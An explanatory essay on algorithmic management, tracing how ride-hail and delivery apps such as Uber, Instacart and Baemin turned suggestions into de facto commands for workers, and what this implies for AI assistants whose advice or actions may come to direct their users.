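# What algorithmic management shows about AI assistants that come to direct their users

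## What is algorithmic management, and when does advice become direction?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, evaluate, reward or discipline work that a human manager would otherwise oversee. Ride-hail apps match drivers with passengers, warehouse systems send staff from shelf to shelf, and scheduling programs draw up the week's shifts. Much of this software uses suggestion interfaces, which present a course of action as optional. They show the worker an offer, a heat map or a recommended route, and the worker taps to accept. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also present much of their output as suggestions, and some of them also carry the suggestions out. Experience with work platforms may therefore help to explain what happens with assistants. One large difference is that a driver depends on the platform for income, while most people who consult an assistant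 can ignore its answer.

A friend might say "Go to the airport now" to someone with a flight to catch. A map app might display it when traffic is building up, and an AI assistant might write it in reply to a question about travel plans. A ride-hail app that tracks refusals might send it to a driver on a slow afternoon. The sentence is an imperative each time, but the friend is plainly not giving an order, while the driver has reason to treat the app's message as more than a tip.

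Thomas Hobbes noticed the same problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that commanders and advisers both use the words "Doe this". He told them apart by the circumstances, arguing that a command rests on the speaker's will and serves the speaker's benefit, while counsel rests on reasons drawn from the listener's benefit. In his view, a person may have a duty to obey a command but cannot have a duty to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring counsel falls on the listener. He added that someone who promises in advance to follow advice has turned it into a command. A driver who has agreed to a platform's rules on refusals is in a similar position. Hobbes also observed that people with the power to command often soften their orders by giving them in "the tune and phrase of Counsell".

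His test of whose benefit the words serve is only part of the answer, however. An adviser may profit from advice that is also good for the listener, and a self-interested adviser is not commanding anyone if everyone can safely ignore the advice.

### Where the term comes from

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. It means "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the institutional arrangements that support those algorithms in practice. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 US cities and 12 passengers, and analysed 128 posts from drivers' online forums and 132 blog posts and other materials from the two companies. They matched three features of the apps to three roles of a human manager: assigning passengers to drivers to making decisions, the map of high-price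 ("surge") areas to supplying information, and the star ratings and acceptance rates to evaluating performance.

Drivers treated the app's ride requests as something close to instructions and its surge map as something close to a tip. They felt pressure to accept as many requests as they could, since a low acceptance rate could get them removed from the app. Ignoring the surge map carried no such penalty, and more than half of the drivers said it did not influence them. Surge areas appeared and vanished too quickly to plan around, and a driver who reached one might find the higher price gone. One driver mostly ignored the map, preferring the knowledge gained from 35 years of living in the city.

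The study does not show how common either reaction was. Its sample included only 21 drivers, 19 of whom worked part time, and company policy ruled out interviews with Uber's and Lyft's own staff. The contrast is still informative because it appears within a single group of drivers, so it is hard to attribute to some drivers being more obedient than others.

Later definitions of algorithmic management are broader. Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee (2023), in *Algorithmic Management*, include the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms in any organisation. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts any tool that fully or partly automates a manager's traditional tasks, even one that only collects data about workers. In its survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across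 France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

The OECD acknowledges that its broad definition raises these numbers, since a program that allocates work schedules is enough to count. Tools that sanction poor performance, which can give a suggestion much of its force, were far rarer, with an adoption rate of 14% across all the countries. Human managers also usually remain involved. *Algorithmic Management*, a review article in the *Weizenbaum Journal*, reports that in most systems the software prompts a manager to step in, and that ride-hail platforms are rare in running without one. Most of the field research concerns platforms and warehouses, so it describes the strong form of algorithmic management better than the typical one.

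### Recommending as a form of direction

The most widely used classification comes from Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, who reviewed research on algorithms across many kinds of workplace. They started from an older division of managerial control, by Richard Edwards (1979), into direction, evaluation and discipline. Direction means specifying what workers should do, in what order and how fast. Under each heading they found two ways in which employers use algorithms:

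- Employers direct workers by restricting, which means showing them only certain information or allowing only certain actions, and by recommending.
- They evaluate workers by recording what they do, for example with a warehouse scanner that logs their movements, and by rating them, often with scores from customers.
- They discipline workers by replacing those who underperform, sometimes automatically, and by rewarding those who comply, often in real time and with devices borrowed from game design.

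Kellogg and colleagues count recommending as a form of direction, alongside restricting. They define it as offering suggestions meant to lead workers to "decisions preferred by the choice architect", the person or organisation that designs the options. By this definition, a recommendation need not be harmful or hard to refuse. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages to put first. It found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. Moving messages with such words up the queue helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. The volunteers presumably wanted the same thing as the charity, so they had little reason to object.

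The outcome was different at a telecommunications company in the same review, where sales staff received recommendations from a machine-learning model but could not see the basis for them. The recommendations often contradicted the staff's own view of which customers were the best targets, and the staff worked on commission. They only pretended to follow the recommendations, and the company eventually fired many of them.

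The classification calls both cases "recommending" because it sorts mechanisms by the employer's goal. The surge map counts as recommending too, although many drivers ignored it. To tell advice from direction, one also has to look at the position of the person receiving the suggestion.

### Four questions

Four questions help describe that position: who set the goal, what the person can know, what they lose by refusing, and whether they have a real alternative.

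The goal matters because a suggestion can be sound for one purpose and poor for another. A ride-hail company wants cars close to waiting passengers, whereas a driver wants a profitable hour, so a trip to an airport already full of idle drivers may serve only the company. The information available to the person matters because nobody can weigh a suggestion without some idea of its likely results. An information asymmetry exists when the system holds relevant facts that the person lacks. For instance, Uber did not show drivers a passenger's destination before they accepted the ride. Kellogg and colleagues note that this made it hard to judge whether the trip would pay.

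The loss from refusing includes pay, standing, future offers, time and effort. Finally, an alternative counts only if the person can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of human autonomy, which requires "meaningful options" as well as freedom from undue influence. A driver can always log off, but that is a poor option when the rent is due and the rival app works the same way.

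The table applies these questions to the four speakers, in the ordinary version of each case.

| Speaker | Who set the goal? | What can the listener know? | What does refusing cost? | Is there a real alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | The listener, who has a flight to catch | The friend's reasons, for the asking | Possibly the flight; at most some irritation from the friend | Yes: leave later or go another way |
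| Map app | The listener, who entered the destination | The route and estimated time, but not the data behind them | Possibly a delay; no penalty from the app | Yes: other routes, other apps, road signs |
| Ride-hail app | Largely the company | Little about demand at the airport or the next fare | Possibly a fare, and standing with the platform | Only at a loss of income, for a driver who needs the work |
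| AI assistant | Usually the user, within limits that companies set | The stated reasons, which may be hard to check | Usually nothing beyond the results of a bad choice | Usually: a search, another assistant, the user's own judgement |

A suggestion that is optional in name becomes a command in practice when the person cannot refuse it without a serious loss, or has no practical means of judging it. By this standard, the ride-hail message comes closest to a command, and the friend's remark is clearly advice. The traveller may have more to lose than the driver, since a missed flight can be expensive, but the friend does not impose that loss, which would follow even if the friend had said nothing. The driver loses standing only because a company has made that the penalty for refusing.

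The other half of the definition is more open to dispute, because a person who cannot judge a suggestion but can freely decline it still has a veto. Calling the suggestion a command may then seem odd, but a veto is of limited use to someone who has no basis for deciding when to use it. This also differs from deference, which means following a suggestion because one trusts the adviser's judgement more than one's own, even when one could refuse without penalty. Deference is often sensible. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar city does well to follow a map app, and can find out fairly soon whether it is reliable.

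The answers depend on the situation rather than the product. If a delivery firm installs the same map app in its vans and disciplines drivers who leave the route, the app's directions become orders. Conversely, a ride-hail driver with a full-time job elsewhere can treat a request to go to the airport much as the traveller treats the friend's advice. Lee and colleagues interviewed some drivers who drove mainly for company and conversation, and the prospect of surge pay had little effect on them.

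### Assistants and the companies behind them

The answers for an AI assistant depend on what it can do and who controls it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. In everyday usage, the term also covers chatbots that only answer questions. An agentic assistant answers questions and also uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds, in its definition of an AI agent, that such a system works with little or no human oversight.

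Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, turned these ideas into working criteria when they documented 30 widely used agents. A system had to:

- make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user;
- pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, through at least three tool calls of its own (a tool call is a request to another program, such as a browser);
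- change things outside the conversation, which in practice meant being able to write to a computer as well as read from it;
- cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

They also placed each agent on a scale of autonomy, from those whose users direct every step to those whose users only observe. A single product can cover much of this range. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, so users may not foresee which requests will have effects outside the chat.

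In the airport example, an assistant that only gives advice writes the sentence and waits. An agentic assistant may have already ordered the taxi, so a user who disagrees has to notice the order, cancel it and perhaps pay a fee. Much then depends on the mandate, meaning what the user has authorised the assistant to do or commit to without asking again.

Uber and Lyft run their own matching software and set the rules for drivers, but the company that offers an AI assistant often did not develop the model behind it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes developers, deployers and users, using definitions drawn from US and Australian government standards. The developer of a general-purpose model creates the underlying system, such as GPT or Claude. The deployer builds an AI system into a product or service, for customers or for use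 inside an organisation. The user relies on the result without modifying it significantly. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own. They point out that a business setting up an agent on such a platform cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour, and that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which the agent will work.

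"Go to the airport now" may therefore reflect the user's own request, the deployer's instructions or the developer's training, and the user cannot tell which from the wording. A travel company's assistant might favour the departure that suits the company, but a customer who suspects this can look elsewhere without losing income. An employee whose firm has deployed the assistant internally may not have that freedom. If the firm records whether staff follow the assistant's suggestions and considers this when evaluating them, the employee is in much the same position as the driver.

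## How did ride-hail apps turn offers into instructions?

In the mid-2010s, Uber drivers who refused rides could lose pay, standing or access to the app, although Uber has long told drivers that they are free to refuse work. The company advertised "total control" over where and when they drove, and the app presented each ride as an offer to accept.

Rosenblat and Stark's *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016) gives the most detailed early account of these controls. They followed Uber drivers for nine months, from December 2014 to September 2015, collecting about 1,350 items from five online forums and interviewing seven drivers in depth. The sample has limits, which they acknowledge. People who post on driver forums may have stronger opinions than other drivers, or may have gone there because something went wrong. The material also mixes people who lived on their Uber income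 with people who drove as a hobby. It is therefore poor evidence of how most drivers felt, but much better evidence of Uber's rules and messages, since drivers posted screenshots and emails from the company.

### A shift in 2015

When a ride request arrived, the driver had about 15 seconds to accept or reject it, without seeing the destination or the fare. Accepting was risky because a short trip might pay only the minimum fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the cheapest trip on Uber's standard service cost the passenger $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20, before fuel and other expenses. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained that he might drive for 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile.

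A driver could avoid such trips only by refusing requests blind, and Uber limited how often anyone could do that. It expected drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests, depending on the case. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* reported that the company routinely warned drivers whose rates fell too low, and made no allowance for rides on which the driver would lose money. Uber also wanted cancellations kept to 5% in San Francisco, and drivers who cancelled unprofitable rides risked deactivation, Uber's term for suspending drivers or removing them permanently. With better information, Ron, who drove in New Jersey and New York, would have turned down mid-afternoon trips to Kennedy airport, which he expected to pay $40 for three hours' work.

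Drivers who can see a passenger's destination may avoid certain neighbourhoods, and Rosenblat and Stark accept that this gave Uber a legitimate reason to hide it. But Uber also hid the fare, which on its own would have revealed much less about the neighbourhood.

Between rides, drivers could check a heat map that showed surge pricing areas in colour. Uber set the surge by the passenger's location, so a driver waiting in an area at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Surges also ended quickly, partly because drivers converged on them and relieved the shortage of cars. "Don't chase the surge" became standard advice to newcomers on the forums.

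Drivers could safely ignore the map, and Uber was happy for it to draw them towards passengers. But Uber objected when drivers turned down ordinary fares because the map led them to expect higher ones. In September 2014 its support staff told one driver that a passenger had complained of an unfair cancellation, apparently made so the driver could wait for surge prices, and that more complaints could lead to deactivation.

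Bonuses brought stricter conditions. Uber offered some drivers an hourly guarantee, for example $22 or $40 an hour, and paid the difference if their fares fell short. A driver who wanted the guarantee typically had to:

- opt in beforehand;
- accept 90% of ride requests;
- stay online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and complete a trip in each hour;
- keep a high rating, and sometimes start trips in a particular area, such as central Los Angeles.

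Uber did not disclose how it chose which drivers to invite. Drivers could decide whether to opt in, but once they had, a refusal that took their acceptance rate below 90% could lose them the whole top-up. This resembles Hobbes's example of someone who promises in advance to follow advice. Rosenblat and Stark describe the arrangement as a way to schedule shift work while keeping the language of choice. They also point out that low ordinary fares made such offers harder to turn down. In Austin, Texas, the standard rate was $1.10 a mile, about half of New York's $2.15.

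Passengers acted as a kind of supervisor during the ride, and rated drivers from one to five stars. To stay on the app, drivers needed an average of around 4.6 over their last 500 rated trips, though this varied somewhat between cities. Some received deactivation notices after low ratings on only their last 25 or 50 trips. Four stars was therefore a failing grade, and some drivers put signs in the car to try to explain this to passengers. Others offered bottled water and phone chargers.

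Uber also emailed drivers advice about which behaviour earned high and low ratings, and presented it as a finding about passengers' preferences. In a lawsuit over whether drivers were employees, the company called these messages "suggestions" and said some drivers wrongly believed they had to follow them. That mistake is easy to understand, because the advice was about pleasing passengers, whose ratings decided who kept working.

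Passengers could also dispute the route. Larry, who drove near Austin, lost about half his pay for one trip after a passenger complained that his route was inefficient. He recovered the money by sending Uber dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn. Uber logged the route of every trip, but Larry needed his own record to challenge what the company concluded from the log.

When a driver tried to stop for the day, the app might show a prompt to confirm going offline, with a claim that demand was very high in the area and the line "Make more money, don't stop now!" Drivers could dismiss it with one tap and no penalty, so it was the least coercive control of the shift. Its influence came from the claim about demand, which drivers had no way to check. On the forums, some drivers doubted the claim, while others were willing to keep driving, sometimes despite serious fatigue.

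### Forecasts that read like measurements

Uber made two kinds of claim about demand. Surge prices were supposed to reflect a measurement that passengers in an area were currently requesting more rides than the available drivers could provide. The company also sent forecasts of busy evenings and weekends. Rosenblat and Stark found that it often used identical language for the two and did not indicate how accurate either was.

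Drivers had learned from the map that high demand often went with higher fares, so when a text or email predicted high demand for the coming weekend, they could easily expect higher fares too. Uber emailed drivers in New Orleans that it expected high demand because of several events in the city, and the driver who posted the email added, "IT SHOULD SURGE." But the forecast didn't guarantee a surge. A surge requires a shortage of drivers, and if enough of them go out because of the forecast, there may not be one.

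Some of the messages that Rosenblat and Stark reproduce were worded as predictions. Uber wrote "we expect" in the New Orleans email and "we predict" in another message about New Year's Eve, so the criticism of its wording fits some messages better than others. But Uber did not tell drivers in any of them how often such forecasts came true, and drivers bore the cost when one failed, because Uber did not normally pay them for waiting. After one quiet night, a driver asked the company's support staff why it had promised the biggest night of the year. They replied that Uber based its predictions on data from previous years and that the predictions would never be "100% accurate".

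### Which rules still hold in 2026?

Uber has dropped or softened several of these rules. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the United States, describes a ride request as "an opportunity—not an assignment" and states that drivers face no penalty or deactivation if they decline any request, let it expire or go offline. Drivers now see their earnings before they accept, so Ron could turn down the trip to Kennedy airport knowing what it paid. In most markets, drivers also see the pickup and drop-off locations and the estimated travel time before accepting.

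Other company documents support the claim about deactivation. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides published by Minnesota's labour department, lists acceptance and cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) does not include low acceptance among the common reasons for losing access, though it still includes a low rating. Drivers in Colorado can appeal within 30 days, and Uber normally has 14 days to answer.

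| Control | Around 2015 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request | About 15 seconds | Requests still expire; Uber's report gives no time limit |
| Information before accepting | No fare or destination | Fare; in most markets, also locations and travel time |
| Acceptance rate | 80% or 90% expected | Not a ground for deactivation, but affects access to rewards |
| Passenger rating | About 4.6 needed to stay active | A minimum still applies in each city |
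| Demand map | Surge areas | Surge pricing, and in some markets a map of predicted demand |
| Hourly guarantee | Conditional on accepting 90% of requests | Not mentioned in Uber's report |
| Message on logging off | Urged some drivers to continue, citing high demand | Not mentioned in Uber's report |

The most important change is that a driver's acceptance rate now affects how well the driver does on the app more than whether the driver can use it. Uber (2026) relaunched its rewards programme, Uber Pro, in February with a summary that begins "accept trips, cancel less". The programme has four tiers: Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond. Under terms last modified in August 2026, Uber calculates the acceptance rate from a driver's last 100 exclusive requests, which it sends to one driver at a time. Requests that the driver lets expire count as refusals. According to Uber's *Understanding acceptance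 and cancellation rates*, a guide for drivers in Mexico, each new request replaces the oldest one in the calculation. A refusal therefore affects the rate until the driver has received 100 newer requests.

The required acceptance rate varies by city. Uber still runs an older version of the programme in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon. To keep a higher tier there, drivers must accept at least 75% of exclusive requests, or 60% in Denver. They must also keep a rating of at least 4.75, above the 4.6 that drivers once needed to stay on the app.

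Under the new version, which covers the rest of the country, drivers in the Gold tier and above receive a larger share of exclusive requests and earn 5% more than Blue drivers on most ordinary trips, though in California the higher pay starts at Platinum. Diamond drivers go to the front of the queue at participating airports, which makes everyone behind them wait longer. "Go to the airport now" is therefore a worse suggestion for a Blue driver than for a Diamond driver, and the Blue driver may be in that tier partly because of how many requests they have refused.

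Whether this contradicts the promise of no penalty depends on what counts as a penalty. Uber can fairly describe the extra 5% as an optional reward, but a driver who has come to rely on it will probably experience losing it as a pay cut. It is unclear from the terms which description is better. Uber does not guarantee that drivers will earn more than they did before the programme, so the gap between the tiers could come from higher pay for Gold drivers or lower pay for Blue drivers.

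Drivers could once check a fare against Uber's fixed rates for time and distance. Uber's *More choice on trip requests* told them that it would no longer post those rates, because they would see the fare on every request. Worker advocates told The Markup, in *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), that fixed rates made it easier to judge whether a trip was worth taking. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned that a hidden formula could learn from drivers' behaviour how low a rate they would accept. Seeing the fare does help drivers decide whether to take a particular trip, and Jason and Ron had asked for roughly that. It helps them less in judging whether the fare is good by the city's standards, or whether pay in general has fallen.

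Uber has also shown some trip details only to drivers who accept enough requests. *Upcoming changes to the Driver app*, an undated notice to drivers in California, said the fare, destination and distance would be visible only to those who had accepted five of their last ten trips. On an older Australian page, Uber reserved the length and direction of trips for drivers in higher tiers who accepted at least 85% of requests. Under such a rule, drivers who refuse too many bad trips can no longer see the details that would help them recognise the next one. Uber's 2026 report does not mention such a condition.

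In 2015 an Uber spokesperson insisted that surge pricing responded only to requests in real time. Uber says in its 2026 report that surge prices now draw on both current and forecast demand. It also describes the Earnings Heatmap, available in some markets, as a prediction of where demand is "likely to be higher". This wording is more candid than some of the earlier messages, but the purpose has not changed. Uber says surge pricing motivates drivers to move towards busy areas or stay online longer.

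### Do drivers choose freely?

Many drivers would not describe their work this way. They like it, prefer it to the other jobs open to them and stop when they want to. In a 2015 survey commissioned by Uber and cited by Rosenblat and Stark, 85% of respondents agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. Uber had an interest in that answer, but Lindsey Cameron, an independent researcher and management scholar at the Wharton School, heard much the same. She drove part time for Uber for three years while she studied the industry, and interviewed 63 drivers over five years for one of her projects. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she had started out believing the usual story that drivers are exploited, but that her research did not support it.

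In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, Cameron recalls drivers who said they liked the work because they earned more than they had at Walmart or a gas station, could look after their families and enjoyed showing passengers their city. Some were immigrants whose qualifications did not count in the United States. Others were returning to work after prison, illness or years of raising children. She herself did not much enjoy driving, but she believed the drivers who said they did.

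Uber adds that drivers can work for its competitors, often with several apps open at once, and that they decline or ignore "a significant share" of its requests. Some of its controls may also help drivers as a group. Uber's 2026 report says that when cars are scarce and the app simply sends the nearest one, some drivers can end up travelling a long way to collect a passenger, earning less and logging off, which makes the shortage worse. A 2024 paper, co-written by an Uber scientist, found that better matching and flexible prices reduce the problem. Uber similarly defends high acceptance rates by arguing that a refusal keeps the passenger waiting and may send another driver further. A rule that costs a driver money on one trip could therefore raise earnings overall. This is a good argument for coordinating drivers, but it does not show that Uber must set the terms.

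Cameron's fullest answer is *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), a seven-year study of ride-hailing. It addresses why people put real effort into jobs with poor conditions, an old question in the sociology of work. Michael Burawoy, who studied a US factory in the 1970s, argued that the work itself could produce workers' consent. Machine operators there treated meeting their quotas as a game they called "making out", which kept them interested and production up. As Cameron explains in Wharton's *When Your Boss is a Computer Program*, sociologists use the phrase for getting the most out of a job, sometimes at the employer's expense.

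Cameron found a modern version in the driver app. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she estimates that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a typical shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a choice, such as whether to take a ride or whose navigation to follow. She calls each choice small but "very real". The choices are also narrow, because the company sets the options. For example, Uber's 2014 agreement let drivers negotiate a lower fare with a passenger but not a higher one.

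Faced with these choices, some drivers followed the app's rules and suggestions closely, hoping to benefit. Others tried to game the app by switching it on and off, moving to busier areas or declining several rides in a row to push up the surge price. On the day before Thanksgiving, one driver in a college town parked outside the dormitories and kept declining trips to the airport, which usually paid $40, until he was offered one for $160.

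Cameron's main finding is that both approaches serve the company. Followers and gamers both feel that they have some control, so they stay online, which is one of the company's chief aims. She defines a "good bad" job as one whose attractions hide structural problems. Drivers have only limited insurance while they wait for a ride, for instance, and may earn less than the minimum wage. Help can also be hard to find when something goes wrong. Cameron once sat in the rain in Washington for three hours without a request while Uber's support staff assured her that her account was working, and the next day they apologised for a fault. A driver she interviewed lost access for three days because the system had confused him with someone else, and he could not pay a utility bill.

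### What does driver satisfaction show?

Drivers' satisfaction may be evidence that they have real autonomy, or it may be a product of the app's design. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) develops the second reading, describing a form of control that works through workers' image of themselves. Advertisements about being one's own boss and game-like features in the app encourage drivers to think of themselves as entrepreneurs, so the work feels freely chosen while the platform remains in charge. Drivers may also feel that they are gaining skills, although knowing how to manipulate Uber's surge prices is of little use elsewhere. The article is a review that proposes a theory of how an app could produce satisfaction, but it does not measure how much of drivers' satisfaction arises this way.

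There is some evidence against it. None of the seven drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed thought of themselves as entrepreneurs because of Uber, and forum members mocked the company's claim that lower fares would raise their earnings as "Uber math". People who don't believe the slogans and still drive presumably have other reasons. The fact that followers and gamers both serve the company's aims doesn't settle much either, because almost anything that makes drivers willing to work serves those aims, including good pay. When the driver outside the dormitories finally took a passenger to the airport, he was useful to Uber and also quadrupled his fare.

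The first reading has weaknesses too. Only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined Uber in 2013 were still active about a year later, so interviews with current drivers tend to miss people who disliked the work and left. Many of Cameron's drivers were also comparing driving with warehouse shifts or gas station jobs. Their preference shows that driving was better than those jobs, which could be true even if the apps controlled them tightly. Drivers' sense of control can also be mistaken. According to a summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *How micro choices and games motivate gig workers* (2024), drivers "felt" that their strategic choices influenced their results. Finding out how often they were right would require pay records.

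It is also possible that many drivers simply put up with the controls because they need the money. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that AI in the workplace has not recreated the consent that Burawoy saw in the factory, and that algorithmic management relies more on surveillance and opaque decisions. Cameron's earlier paper, *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, described drivers' consent as more fragile than previous theories had suggested, partly because they work as independent contractors.

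Much of the disagreement eases if we separate drivers' freedom to choose their hours from their freedom to refuse a particular ride. Drivers praise flexibility more often than anything else, and Uber does give them far more of it than a factory or shop would. Their satisfaction is good evidence that they can choose their hours, but much weaker evidence of how free they are once online, since people can gladly choose a job in which they take orders. When the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" with employment rights, it gave weight to the control Uber had over them once they logged on.

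Records of refusals would be better evidence about individual rides than drivers' statements about the job as a whole. Uber has these records, but its 2026 report does not quantify the "significant share" of requests that drivers turn down or compare refusals between tiers. When Uber relaunched Uber Pro, it lowered the acceptance rate that drivers need for Gold, which offers a possible test. If drivers close to the old threshold then began to refuse more rides, they had probably accepted some earlier rides more to meet the threshold than because they wanted them.

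## How do delivery apps bind couriers to a suggested order, route or time?

Food delivery apps often combine several orders into a batch for one courier, whereas ride-hail drivers usually carry one passenger at a time. Each order in the batch has its own customer and predicted arrival time. The app also recommends a route. On some platforms, couriers with a good record can sign up for shifts before everyone else.

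A courier who wants the good order in a batch may have to take the bad one too, and a delay at the first door can make every later delivery late. In Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), Zhai Zhongguo, a courier for the Chinese company JD, recalls that some housing compounds kept delivery scooters out, so he had to walk to the customer and back, which took at least 20 minutes.

### Why did Instacart's couriers have less freedom?

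Couriers in the United States have done much the same work under quite different rules. Between October 2018 and February 2019, Griesbach, Reich and colleagues surveyed 955 couriers for Instacart, DoorDash, Postmates, Uber Eats, GrubHub, Shipt and other platforms, and interviewed 55 of them, for *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (2019). All the platforms used software to assign and evaluate work, but Instacart, the largest grocery platform, gave its couriers the least choice.

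Instacart's "shoppers" signed up for shifts a week ahead. Those with "early access" could choose shifts on Sunday at 9 a.m., while the rest waited until Wednesday, when often no shifts were left. To keep early access, shoppers had to work at least 90 hours over three weeks, or average 25 hours a weekend over three weekends. Erica, a shopper in California, once signed up a minute and a half late and got only about five hours for the following week.

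Refusing an order on Instacart was tedious too. DoorDash and Postmates had a button for refusing orders, but Instacart's shoppers had to ignore the request while the phone pinged for four minutes. The app ended a shift after four ignored orders in a row. Shoppers who then failed to log back in within two hours received a "reliability incident", and those with more than five in 30 days lost early access. Sara, in New York, ignored the same badly paid order 27 times in one afternoon. If each request lasted the full four minutes, she spent nearly two unpaid hours refusing one job. Delia, in California, said support staff texted shoppers who kept refusing an order and told them they had to take it, which was untrue.

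Griesbach and colleagues call this regime "algorithmic despotism". Burawoy had used "despotic" to describe foremen's arbitrary rule in the period before employers learned to win workers' consent. Griesbach and colleagues argue that the term fits Instacart because shoppers controlled neither their hours nor what they did during them, and got no explanation for the software's decisions. Shoppers could spend a whole shift without an order and never find out why.

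Other platforms found couriers without this much pressure. On Postmates, people turned on the app when they wanted to work. Shipt, which also delivers groceries, raised the pay on orders that couriers kept declining. DoorDash was in between. Its couriers could decline an order with one tap, but those with low acceptance rates missed the bonuses for busy periods, as also happens in ride-hailing.

Instacart's shoppers also rated their job satisfaction lower, at 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 among couriers who worked mainly for other platforms. They earned about as much as the others, roughly $13 an hour including tips, and the gap in satisfaction remained large after Griesbach and colleagues adjusted for earnings, hours and background.

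Some of the Instacart shoppers' anger was probably about pay rather than control. Late in 2018, the company replaced its fixed rate per item with a variable formula, and most of the shoppers interviewed who had worked under both saw their earnings fall sharply. Griesbach and colleagues recruited their sample through Facebook, so it does not represent all couriers, and a food workers' union helped fund the research.

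The differences in rules are better established than the differences in mood, because couriers who had worked for several platforms described the rules in similar terms. Before the study came out, Instacart introduced a way to take orders without signing up for a shift, which showed that the company had a choice about its rules.

### The "AI mode" in South Korea

Lee (2024), in *The "AI Mode"*, describes two settings that riders for Baemin and Coupang Eats in South Korea can choose between. The general mode lets riders accept or decline each order. The AI delivery mode, which is on by default, assigns orders automatically and removes that option.

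Riders can switch from AI mode to the general mode, but they then lose most of the bonuses. Those who reject several orders may also lose access to the app for hours or even days. In AI mode, the good orders often come bundled with what Korean riders call "shit calls", which pay little, go a long way or end in an unpopular neighbourhood. Riders can therefore still refuse AI mode, but once they have accepted it they can no longer refuse individual orders.

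Lee worked as a courier in the Netherlands for a month, followed two online groups of about 300 riders each, and interviewed 12 people, eight of them riders. She found three responses to automatic assignment. Some young riders in South Korea were curious and experimented with it, a few of them on their own YouTube channels. Riders with an hourly wage or another source of income were mostly neutral. Full-time, self-employed riders were frustrated because a bad order directly reduced their earnings.

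Being unable to decline an order matters much more to couriers who earn less when a trip is long. Riders for Thuisbezorgd, the largest delivery platform in the Netherlands, can't decline orders either, but they rarely complain about it. They are employees and earn the same hourly wage whether a trip is long or short. Chloe, a student who delivered for Thuisbezorgd, said she would earn her wage even on a quiet day.

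Lee argues that the "accept or decline" button is largely symbolic, and that riders in a stigmatised job value it because it helps them feel they are their own boss. This may underrate the button, since Shin, a 54-year-old Korean rider, told her that he met his financial goals on days when he could pick his orders. He also admired the AI mode's efficiency, but was uneasy about how quickly riders were "getting used to the convenience".

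Lee did too few interviews to show how common each response is. The three Korean riders she interviewed were in their early 30s or their 50s, so her evidence about curious young riders presumably comes from the online groups. The penalties are also hard to establish, because riders have to guess the rules from experience. In a small experiment by FNV, a Dutch union federation, Uber drivers who refused three jobs waited longer for the next one. The longer wait could have been a penalty, but Lee reports no comparison group, and low demand could also have caused it.

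### How does a predicted time become a deadline?

Delivery apps predict an arrival time to inform the customer. The prediction becomes a deadline for the rider when the platform measures the rider against it, and for years Chinese platforms fined riders who missed it.

*对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from Shanghai's market regulator to a city legislator, explains how platforms there estimate delivery times. The software takes into account distance, traffic, weather and time of day, and allows time for the restaurant to prepare the food and for the rider to collect it, travel to the customer's building, get inside and hand it over. Riders control only some of this. A slow kitchen can use up the time before they set off, and under the old system they could still lose part of their pay if the food arrived late.

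Competition made the estimates shorter. According to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), the average delivery in China took 10 minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier. Better dispatching may have saved some of that time, but riders who broke traffic rules could also have contributed. If riders speed to meet a deadline, the data will include their faster trips, and the software may then predict a shorter time for the same journey than a law-abiding rider needs.

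In *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), another reply to a legislator, the Shanghai regulator reported that platforms had removed trips with traffic violations or implausibly short times from their data. This will miss some violations, since a rider can jump a red light unseen and still arrive at a believable time.

Customers add to the pressure. In a survey of 2,569 Shanghai residents, published by the city's evening paper in *违法行为频发或因平台"计件制* (2025), 46% said they chased up late orders, and 14% did so once an order was more than five minutes late. About 7% said they would leave a bad review for a delay of under five minutes.

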